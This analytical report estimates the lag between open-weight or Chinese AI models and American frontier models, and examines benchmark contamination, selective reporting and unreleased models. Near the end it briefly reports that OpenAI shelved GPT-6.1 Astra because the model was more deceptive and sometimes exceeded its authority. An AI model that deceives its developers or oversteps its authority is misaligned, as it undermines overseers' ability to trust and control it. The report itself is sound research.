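Epoch AI calculates the 8-point gap by subtracting one best estimate from another, but it allows for error in the scores when calculating the four-month lag. To do this, it draws random samples from its benchmark results, with repeats, and refits the index to each sample. If the open-weight model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up, even if its best estimate is lower. Epoch AI notes that the lag grows to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher. Rounding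 and the uneven timing of releases could easily account for the remaining 0.4 months.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how much such rules can affect the lag. Epoch AI scored it at 151.6. The table gives its lag on the day of release, calculated in three ways from Epoch AI's scores and dates. The last row assumes, for illustration, that the samples could not separate K2.6 from closed models scoring up to 154.2.

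| Rule | Count starts | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Match K2.6 to GPT-5 (150.0) and count from GPT-5's release | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| Count from the first model with a higher score, Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Treat models up to GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) as ties and count from the next better release | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 months |

None of these is a miscalculation, but the 5% rule would make the lag look shorter when data are poor. The less Epoch AI knows about an open-weight model, the more the model's score varies between samples, and the more easily it counts as having caught up with newer closed models. Four months is better read as the shortest lag that the scores plausibly allow, and six months as the central estimate.

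### The published estimates

DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier. UK AISI made its estimate by comparing success rates directly, without an index. It ran open and closed models on the same 70 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and matched each open model to the older closed model with the most similar success rate. It has a larger set of 96 tasks but used these 70 so that it could compare new models with old results.

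For its latest cyber estimate, Epoch AI used a separate index, the Cyber ECI, which it built earlier in 2026 from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can write exploits.

| Source | Date | Compared | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models since 2023 | ECI | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3) |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
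| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4 and the frontier | Its own assessment | 3–6 months |
| Stanford | 2026 | American and Chinese models | Scores only | None given: a 2.7% score gap |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 and American models | Nine benchmarks in five fields, some private | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, January to May | ECI | 4 months, or 6 without the 5% rule |
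| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 against closed models | Its own cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | A revised set of benchmarks | About 6 months, from the release dates |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Furniture assembly photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber ECI | 6–7 months |

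### Differences that come from the comparison

Epoch AI estimates a lag of seven months for China and four months for open-weight models. Most of the difference probably comes from the method rather than from a disagreement or rapid Chinese progress. The seven-month average includes the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4, while the four-month average starts in 2026 and uses the generous rule on ties. Without that rule, the four-month average would be six months.

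Comparing Chinese models with American ones now involves nearly the same models as comparing open models with closed ones, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. In 2024, however, Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B on par with the best closed model, so the gap between open and closed models disappeared for a time. Because Meta is an American company, its release did not reduce China's lag.

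Epoch AI describes the four-month gap of May 2026 as slightly larger than the one it found in October 2025. The evidence for an increase is weak, because the earlier estimate's 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months includes four. Epoch AI also switched from averaging the lag across levels of the index in October to averaging it across days in May.

CAISI's eight-month estimate may also be closer to Epoch AI's results than it appears. On the ECI, the best American score barely rose between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of Gemini 3 Pro in November. A Chinese model that matched GPT-5 in April 2026 was therefore about eight months behind counting from GPT-5's release, as CAISI does, but about five months behind counting from the release of a better American model, as Epoch AI does. American scores may have risen more over that period on CAISI's benchmarks, so the different starting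 points might not explain the whole gap between the estimates.

By July CAISI was matching GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. That is two months shorter than the lag in May, but the two are not directly comparable because CAISI changed its benchmarks between the reports. It removed a test on which V4 had done badly and added one on which GLM-5.2 was weak.

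### Disagreements that remain

The estimates for V4 are the best place to look for real disagreement because they all assess the same model. DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months, while CAISI got two months using DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks and eight using its own suite. CAISI counted from release dates both times, so the difference between its two results comes from the benchmarks, possibly because the public ones were contaminated.

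UK AISI's results for V4 are closer to CAISI's than UK AISI's headline range of four to seven months suggests. On the 70 short cyber tasks, UK AISI judged V4 comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) places V4 somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the lag five to eight months. On UK AISI's main simulated attack, V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. V4's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months. The bottom of UK AISI's range comes from GLM-5.2 on the short tasks, for which Clark gives a more exact lag of 4.3 months.

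UK AISI also says that the cyber gap has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. Outsiders can't check this, because the older figures come from internal tests. UK AISI kept the same 70 tasks, which makes the comparison more credible, though only eight of them are at expert level.

Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months might mean that the lag in cyber capabilities has grown again. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had scored about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI. A jump like that immediately widens the gap in scores but leaves the lag unchanged at first, since the follower's models still match the same older models. The lag grows later if the follower takes longer than usual to match the new model. To stay four months behind, an open-weight developer would have had to match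 Mythos Preview by August. UK AISI had warned that its July result was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump.

Either a slow response to the jump or the difference between their tests could explain both institutes' figures. Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI test the ability to write exploits, the skill on which Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did poorly in the joint British and American assessment. UK AISI's tasks also cover cryptography, attacks on websites and working out how a program functions without its source code. The two institutes would have to test GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same tasks to distinguish between these explanations.

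### Widening or steady

The apparent trend depends on whether an analyst measures the gap in points or in months. Suppose China stays seven months behind while the American pace rises from 8 ECI points a year to 15.5, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2024. On a chart of scores, the vertical gap then grows from about 5 points to 9, although the lag is still seven months.

CAISI plots scores of this kind, so the lines on its charts could separate without China falling further behind in time. In its May report, CAISI described the American lead as roughly eight months and did not say the lead was widening. Percentages have the opposite problem. Once the leader's score nears 100%, it can rise very little, so the gap shrinks even if the follower's lag stays the same. Artificial Analysis combines benchmark results into its index, so the index may show some of this effect. A widening gap on CAISI's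 scale would therefore be consistent with a steady one on Artificial Analysis' index.

To compare the trends, an analyst would have to convert both series into months, using tests that stayed the same throughout. Artificial Analysis' change of method in autumn 2026 and CAISI's revision of its benchmarks between May and July interrupt their respective series, unless the evaluators rescore the older models on the new tests.

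## Correcting for contaminated and hand-picked benchmarks

An estimate of the lag in months is only as reliable as the scores behind it. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and by eight months on CAISI's own, which may mean that public scores exaggerate what Chinese models can do. There is good evidence that public scores exaggerate ability, but much less evidence on how much this changes the gap with American models.

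### How a public score can overstate ability

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. In each, a model must fix a fault that a human programmer had already fixed, so the answers were online before the test existed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used one model to question three others about every problem. All three (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini wrote out the exact code change for a problem when given only its identification number.

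This kind of contamination can shrink a gap even if both sides have seen the test. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the items and would solve a share p of the rest unaided:

score = c + (1 − c) × p

Two models that would score 78% and 44% on new items will score 89% and 72% if both have memorised half the test, which narrows the gap from 34 points to 17.

A developer can also raise a score without using any test items, by training the model on many similar tasks in the same format. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, note that developers can easily do this for public benchmarks. They write that Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the benchmarks they selected, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work. Such training builds some real skill, but the score is misleading when an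 analyst takes it as a measure of how well the model would do unfamiliar work.

Finally, developers can leave out benchmarks on which a model did badly, or test several versions of the model and report only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, let a few companies test private versions and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

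Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores is probably a lucky one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% margin, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high. That could lift a model several places, although a 21-point lead implies only a 53% chance of beating an equal model in a vote.

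Companies gain more if their versions really differ, but how much more is unclear. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They name Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the main beneficiaries, so the distortion probably exaggerated the American lead on this leaderboard.

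Developers also decide how to run their own tests. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compares 194 self-reported scores with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. The self-reported scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). Contamination is unlikely to explain this difference, since it would raise both scores. Better prompts, larger computing budgets and selective reporting are more likely causes. GPT-5.5 led V4 by five points on one of CAISI's science tests, so an analyst who compared a self-reported score for V4 with an independent one for GPT-5.5 might see no gap.

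### Detecting contamination

The clearest evidence of contamination is a model reciting test items it was not shown. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for this in four Chinese base models, which have had the first, general stage of training but not the later tuning. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test. Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

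| Base model | Developer | Leaked items on HumanEval, a coding test | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 74% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the correction, ERNIE drops from first place to last. Its HumanEval score falls from 100% to under 4%, which is surely too low, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems unaided. But the developers differ so much that one correction for all Chinese models would make little sense, since it would penalise DeepSeek for leaks that are mostly Baidu's.

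A model may have learned from a test even if it cannot repeat the items word for word. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes exact copies of test items from paraphrases, exposure to solution templates, and public discussion of the test. A search for exact copies misses the other three, and each kind may affect scores differently.

A finished model's output can also be evidence that it was exposed to a benchmark. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives models tasks to do on a computer and grades the results with hidden tests. Qin and colleagues used an automatic judge to find cases where a model, while solving a task, stated a rule that appears only in those tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did this on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, K3, on one. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests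 check, though its instructions contained none of them. A model might guess conventional ranges, and the judge may have made mistakes, but neither would easily explain the increase from K3 to K3.1 Pro.

Statistical methods are less dependable. One such method checks whether a model predicts a benchmark's text better than similar text it has never seen. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three statistical methods on 25 models, and the methods were right in only 201 of 335 tests. One flagged ordinary differences between two sets of text as signs of training, another needed more text than a benchmark contains, and the third couldn't identify which part of a benchmark the developer had used. If a method flags a model, that may justify a closer look, but a model that isn't flagged may still have an unsound score.

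### Using new, altered or secret items

Analysts can avoid much of this work by testing models on items they can't have seen. Mathematics competitions provide new ones every year. When Artificial Analysis ran the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American school competition, seven Chinese models scored an average of 21% lower on the newer paper and twelve Western models scored 10% lower. A gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. In two other groups' results for the same papers, the gap was about four percentage points and less than one. The evidence that new problems lower the Chinese models' scores more is therefore weak, and all the models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

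New programming tasks take more work to produce. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve's DeepSWE consists of 113 tasks that its developers wrote from scratch and never added to the public projects they concern. Its grading programs are also handwritten, so that they check what the code does rather than whether it matches a particular solution.

Once developers have seen a benchmark's tasks, an evaluator can alter them so that a memorised answer no longer works. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo's benchmark, MaxxBench, does this by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. In a replication by Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. But the scores may have fallen because the altered tasks are harder. The replication also included no American models, so it can't show whether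 Chinese models depend more on familiar tasks than American ones do.

Paraphrasing is a milder alteration that changes the wording but keeps the problem the same. It can expose a model that has memorised the text, but a model that has learned how to solve the problem from the original will still pass.

A held-out benchmark gives the most lasting protection, but only its owner can check whether the tasks are fair. CAISI used two held-out benchmarks in its assessment of V4, so its results can show how much secrecy matters.

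### CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4

The two held-out benchmarks were PortBench, which CAISI built, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, and ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract visual puzzles. "Semi-private" means a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

Log odds are a fairer way to compare gaps on different tests than percentage points, for the reasons given with CAISI's fitted scale. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%:

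ln(0.78 / 0.22) − ln(0.44 / 0.56) = 1.27 + 0.24 = 1.51

GPT-5.5 therefore had about 4.5 times V4's odds of success. The table gives the same calculation for every benchmark except the three in mathematics, where scores are too close to 100% for log odds to be reliable. It also includes two other American models that CAISI tested. The figures are approximate because PortBench gives partial credit.

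| Benchmark | Availability | V4 Pro behind GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini behind GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 behind GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | Public | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Public | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| PortBench | Held-out | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Held-out | 1.5 | No result | 0.8 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | From a public website | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

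In the first five rows, V4's public scores look clearly inflated. V4 trails by 0.3 to 1.0 on the public tests and by 1.5 on both held-out tests. If secrecy were the only difference between the tests, an analyst could conclude that most of V4's apparent closeness on FrontierScience and SWE-bench Verified was false.

The last row weakens this conclusion. CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 hacking challenges on a public training website, yet V4's gap on it is at least as large as on the secret tests. V4 may be worse at long tasks with tools, and at unfamiliar puzzles, than at answering science questions. DeepSeek might also have trained V4 mainly for the tests it reported, which did not include the hacking challenges.

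GPT-5.4 mini makes that second explanation less convincing. It is a smaller model from the same company as GPT-5.5, and its gaps of 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.6 on PortBench follow almost the same pattern as V4's. This is not a good reason to think that OpenAI contaminated its small model but not its large one. Small or less advanced models may fall further behind on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, whoever makes them.

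Another reason to doubt contamination is how much V4 would have had to memorise. If it were really 1.5 behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, as it is on PortBench, it would have scored about 49% instead of 74%. Making up the difference would have required memorising about half the benchmark while GPT-5.5 memorised none. DeepSeek's V4-Flash base model recited no more than 13% of any of the 20 benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tried, and nothing from the main set of GPQA questions. SWE-bench was not among the 20, and V4 Pro is a different model, so this doesn't rule out heavy memorisation.

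Flaws in SWE-bench Verified could also hide a large gap. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of its 500 problems that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In many cases the tests reject correct solutions or check for features that the problem never mentions. If no model could pass these 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and GPT-5.5 would already be close to it. Dropping them would then give GPT-5.5 a score of 97% and V4 a score of 89%, and the gap would grow from 0.4 to 1.4, nearly the PortBench figure. But models do pass some of them, partly from memory. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The real effect must therefore be smaller, and it is not caused by anything Chinese developers did.

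One result suggests that V4's scores on familiar benchmarks were inflated. V4 and GPT-5.4 mini were within three points of each other on both SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, but on an early DeepSWE leaderboard V4 scored 8% and GPT-5.4 mini 24%. But V4 may have worked poorly with the agent program used there, or OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.4 mini on more tasks of that sort.

Together, these results support CAISI's finding that V4 is well behind on several kinds of work. They don't show that contamination is why V4 looks closer on public tests. An analyst could reasonably assume that public tests somewhat understate how far behind V4 is, but shouldn't correct for the whole difference between the public and held-out gaps.

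### Comparisons across more benchmarks

A wider comparison, published in 2026, measures the gap in months between open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. For most benchmarks, it takes score levels 5 points apart and counts the time between the first closed model to reach each level and the first open one. This produced about 110 measurements. It estimates that open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. Counting only Chinese open models gave much the same results for the period since mid-2024.

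This is better evidence than CAISI's table because it doesn't depend on one Chinese model or two secret tests. But the private and public benchmarks also differ in content. For example, all three reasoning benchmarks are private, and reasoning had the largest gap. Developers reported some of the public test scores themselves, which could make the public gap look too small if open developers reported more of them or exaggerated more.

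Other flaws could make the gap measured on private benchmarks too large. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and developers of closed models may have seen ARC-AGI items when testers ran the items through the developers' services. The effect of secrecy is therefore probably smaller than the roughly four months between the two estimates.

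On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, in which tests with private tasks or answers make up 60% of the total. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points on the previous version to 12, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 46. But Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best models that people could download were 26 points behind.

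Only days before version 5 of the index, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index. In version 5 it was 11 points behind. The models had hardly had time to change, so the new set of tests must have caused nearly all of this shift. But Artificial Analysis changed much more than the tests' secrecy. It removed three benchmarks, added two and revised three others.

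Two tests account for more than half of the new 12-point gap. Terminal-Bench-Science, a new set of scientific research tasks, counts for 15% of the index. Opus 5.5 scored 59% on it and K3.1 Pro 34%, which contributes 0.15 × 25, or nearly 4 points. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of an older set of expert questions, counts for 10% and contributes about 3 more, from scores of 68% and 37%. Artificial Analysis describes the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 and the physics benchmark CritPt v2 as private, but not these two. Harder or different tasks therefore look like a more important cause of the gap than secrecy.

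The way Artificial Analysis chose the physics questions also widened the gap. It started with 70 and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, Opus 5.5 scored 61% and K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 16 points. If both models could solve all 30 removed questions, the gap on the full set would be 9 points. Removing easy questions makes a test more informative about the best models, but the extra 7 points are not evidence of contamination.

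Contamination on Terminal-Bench 4.0 also has little effect on the result. K3.1 Pro had the highest score on this test, 67%, and its output sometimes included the test's hidden rules. But the test counts for 10% of the index, so even if K3.1 Pro lost all credit for the 14% of tasks where its output included such a rule, its index score would fall by only about 1.4 points.

### Whether Chinese developers are a special case

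Contamination distorts a comparison between countries most when one side has more of it, but nobody has shown convincingly that one side does. OpenAI tested only American models for memorised SWE-bench problems, while Qin and colleagues tested only Chinese models on other benchmarks. Both found contamination, but their methods differ too much to tell which side had more.

SPAR found no statistically significant difference between American and Chinese developers in how far their self-reported scores exceeded independent ones. If the two groups were equally prone to exaggerate, a difference at least as large as the one it measured would arise by chance 29% of the time. Its 194 comparisons were spread over many developers and 15 benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. The result is still a good reason to discount self-reported American scores as much as Chinese ones.

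People who declare a benchmark contaminated may benefit from doing so. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that contaminated tests can make rivals, especially open-source models, look better than they are, so OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to abandon SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI's criticism of the test is more believable because it also published evidence against its own models.

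CAISI's secret tests require more trust, because CAISI has an interest in American success and outsiders can't examine PortBench to see whether its tasks happen to suit American models. Committing to the suite in advance doesn't help if the tasks were one-sided from the start. CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, but no one could repeat the test from a description alone.

Public tests can sometimes provide a check. Cloutier and colleagues, who argue that open models catch up faster in each generation, chose newer public benchmarks to limit memorisation. On these, GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months. CAISI used a different set of tests and also judged the two models similar. When a government with a stake in the result and a private firm match the same two models using different benchmarks, hidden bias and contamination probably did not change the result much.

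### What a fair test would need

An evaluator who wanted to isolate contamination would write one large pool of new tasks and divide it at random into a public half and a secret half. The two halves would then have the same kinds of task and the same difficulty. After developers had trained new models, the evaluator would test American and Chinese ones on both halves and calculate, in log odds:

extra inflation = (follower's public score − follower's secret score) − (leader's public score − leader's secret score)

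A positive result would mean that the follower had gained more from the public items. The random division is essential. Applying the formula to SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, which contain different kinds of work, gives an "extra inflation" of 1.1 for DeepSeek's V4 and 1.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A reader who took these figures as a measure of cheating would conclude that OpenAI's model had cheated slightly more.

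The test would have to be large. With scores near 50%, an evaluator would need about 125 tasks in each half for an 80% chance of detecting an extra inflation of 1.0, and about 500 to detect 0.5. DeepSWE's 113 tasks would be too few to detect even the larger inflation. The evaluator would also have to give every model equally good tools and settings, since poor elicitation of one model could distort its results on new tasks more than on familiar ones.

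Artificial Analysis already does something similar with AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It has published some of the questions and adjusted the selection so that models perform about the same on the public and private sets. If a later model does much better on the public questions, that gap will be easier to interpret than a gap between scores on two unrelated benchmarks.

*EvalSafetyGap* recommends recording the time from a benchmark's release to a model's training cutoff, the kind of contamination an audit tested for, and how often the audit's method raises false alarms. A model whose training ended before the public half was released would be a useful control, because it should do equally well on both halves.

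An evaluator testing closed models could protect the secret half by using each batch of tasks only once, or by getting the developer to agree not to keep them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) instead proposes publishing tests in a form that works for evaluation but that models can't learn from. That would let outsiders inspect the tasks without spoiling them.

Until such a method is in regular use, the evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of the secret tasks before testing and release the tasks themselves a year later. Chinese researchers could then confirm that nobody had changed the tasks after seeing the scores, and rerun the open-weight models to check the results.

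## Allowing for unreleased models

Even a fair benchmark covers only the models that outsiders can run. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model at the time, on 3 September 2026. Two days later, according to the company, an unreleased model finished a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids move. An analyst who tested Astra that week could have accurately measured the capabilities of the best public American models and still underestimated those of unreleased ones.

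### Deriving the correction

Suppose the leader first has some capability internally on date L and releases a model with it after a delay of a months. The follower first has the same capability on date F and releases it after b months. The public lag is the time between the two releases:

public lag = (F + b) − (L + a)

The internal lag is F − L, so rearranging gives

internal lag = public lag + a − b

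Say the leader has the capability in January and releases it in May, a delay of four months. The follower releases an equal model in December, so the public lag is seven months. If the follower waited only one month before release, it had the capability in November, and the internal lag is 7 + 4 − 1 = 10 months.

A follower that withholds its best model looks weaker than it is. If the public lag is still seven months, but the leader waits one month to release its model and the follower waits four, the internal lag is 7 + 1 − 4 = 4 months. If the follower waited eight months, the two sides would be level internally, but the public lag would still be seven months. If the follower never released the model, analysts would keep testing an older one, and their estimate of the lag would grow every day.

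The formula must use the delays for the models being compared. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which gave a public lag of about six months. To correct that figure, an analyst needs to know how long OpenAI held GPT-5.2 before releasing it and how long Z.ai held GLM-5.2. Adding any time that an American company held a stronger model in the summer of 2026 would exaggerate the American lead. That delay will matter once a Chinese developer releases a model equal to the stronger one.

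If OpenAI held GPT-5.2 for one to three months before release and Z.ai held GLM-5.2 for up to two, the internal lag was between 6 + 1 − 2 = 5 months and 6 + 3 − 0 = 9 months. These delays are assumptions, but even delays this modest produce a four-month range.

### American release delays in 2026

For three of the four American models in the table, the public record gives dates from which to calculate at least a minimum delay.

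| Model | Dated evidence of internal use | Outside access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February: staff get an early version | 7 April: about 50 selected organisations | 6 weeks to restricted access |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August: OpenAI publishes mathematics results | 3 September, in stages | At least 33 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September: OpenAI describes internal tests | OpenAI cancelled the October launch | Unknown |
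| OpenAI's unnamed mathematics model | 5 September: Navier–Stokes proof | None by 7 October | At least 32 days |

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview after an alignment review, a check for signs that the model would act against its developer's intentions. In April it gave about 50 companies and institutions access for defensive security work, according to DataLearnerAI's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card深度解读* (2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among them, and reports that Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release. Selected partners therefore waited six weeks, and everyone else had to wait longer.

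The start of Astra's delay is less clear. OpenAI writes in *GPT‑6 Astra* that it rolled the model out internally "weeks before launch". But an internal version had already produced the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which appeared on 1 August. The same post mentions that another unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry by May. If that model was an early Astra, the delay for mathematics was more than three months. OpenAI doesn't identify the model, so this is speculation.

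"Internal use" can also mean several things. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass an alignment evaluation and then a period of restricted use before the company made them widely available to staff as coding agents. Researchers could have been testing Astra on mathematics well before that. The best starting date for a capability estimate is the date of the first test in which the model showed the relevant skill, which may differ between skills.

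On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after evaluations over the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety rules. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over "several weeks" to strengthen its protections. Safety work could therefore account for most of the known delay.

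Some of Astra's capabilities remained restricted after its release on 3 September. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and kept the most advanced cyber functions for a group of testers. In November, it also restricted access to GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. According to PYMNTS, only approved security customers could use it.

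OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its authority, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model was also better at complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so OpenAI had a capability that its public models may have lacked.

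That capability could still be released under another name. OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. By late October Artificial Analysis was testing two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Sol scored 55 on the firm's index, slightly below the original Astra's 57, so its score doesn't indicate how strong the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra was.

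### The model behind the mathematics

OpenAI disclosed its unnamed mathematics model on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It had been training the model since 28 August and called it "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". In October it published 722 manuscripts the model wrote when given about 4,000 problems. The company was working on a release but gave no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

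Some of the model's success may be due to the computing power behind it. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the effort used roughly 130 billion output tokens. Without a test of Astra with the same computing power, outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from a better model and how much from a larger effort. The later manuscripts are more informative about this because the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI sells.

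Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others the day after publication. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. This check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but it can't show how much help the model had. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat claims that a single agent solved problems in one attempt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

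Together, the proofs are good evidence that OpenAI had a stronger mathematical system than the one it was selling. They are weak evidence of its lead in other fields, and an analyst can't use them to estimate a lead in months without earlier models' results on the same problems.

These cases probably overstate the usual American delay, because companies and journalists pay more attention to a model held back than to one released on schedule. But the figures for Astra and the mathematics model are only minimums. ChinaTalk's two-month allowance is compatible with both facts. A general four-month delay, as in the first example above, would need more evidence, although individual models have probably waited that long. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a model that did well on mathematics olympiad problems and had no plans to release it or a similar one in the following months, according to The Decoder's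 *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*.

### How much a restricted model changes the gap

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes Mythos Preview alongside two American models that were already public, so readers can see what difference the restricted model makes. The table gives scores in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Gap to best public model | Gap with Mythos included |
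|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 | 36 | 38 |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 | 19 | 36 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 | 31 | 31 |

Including the restricted Mythos Preview adds only two points to the PortBench gap between the countries, which is less than the margin of error, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good and anyone could buy access to it. An analyst who looked only at Anthropic's models would see the gap double, from 19 points with Opus 4.8 to 38 with Mythos Preview.

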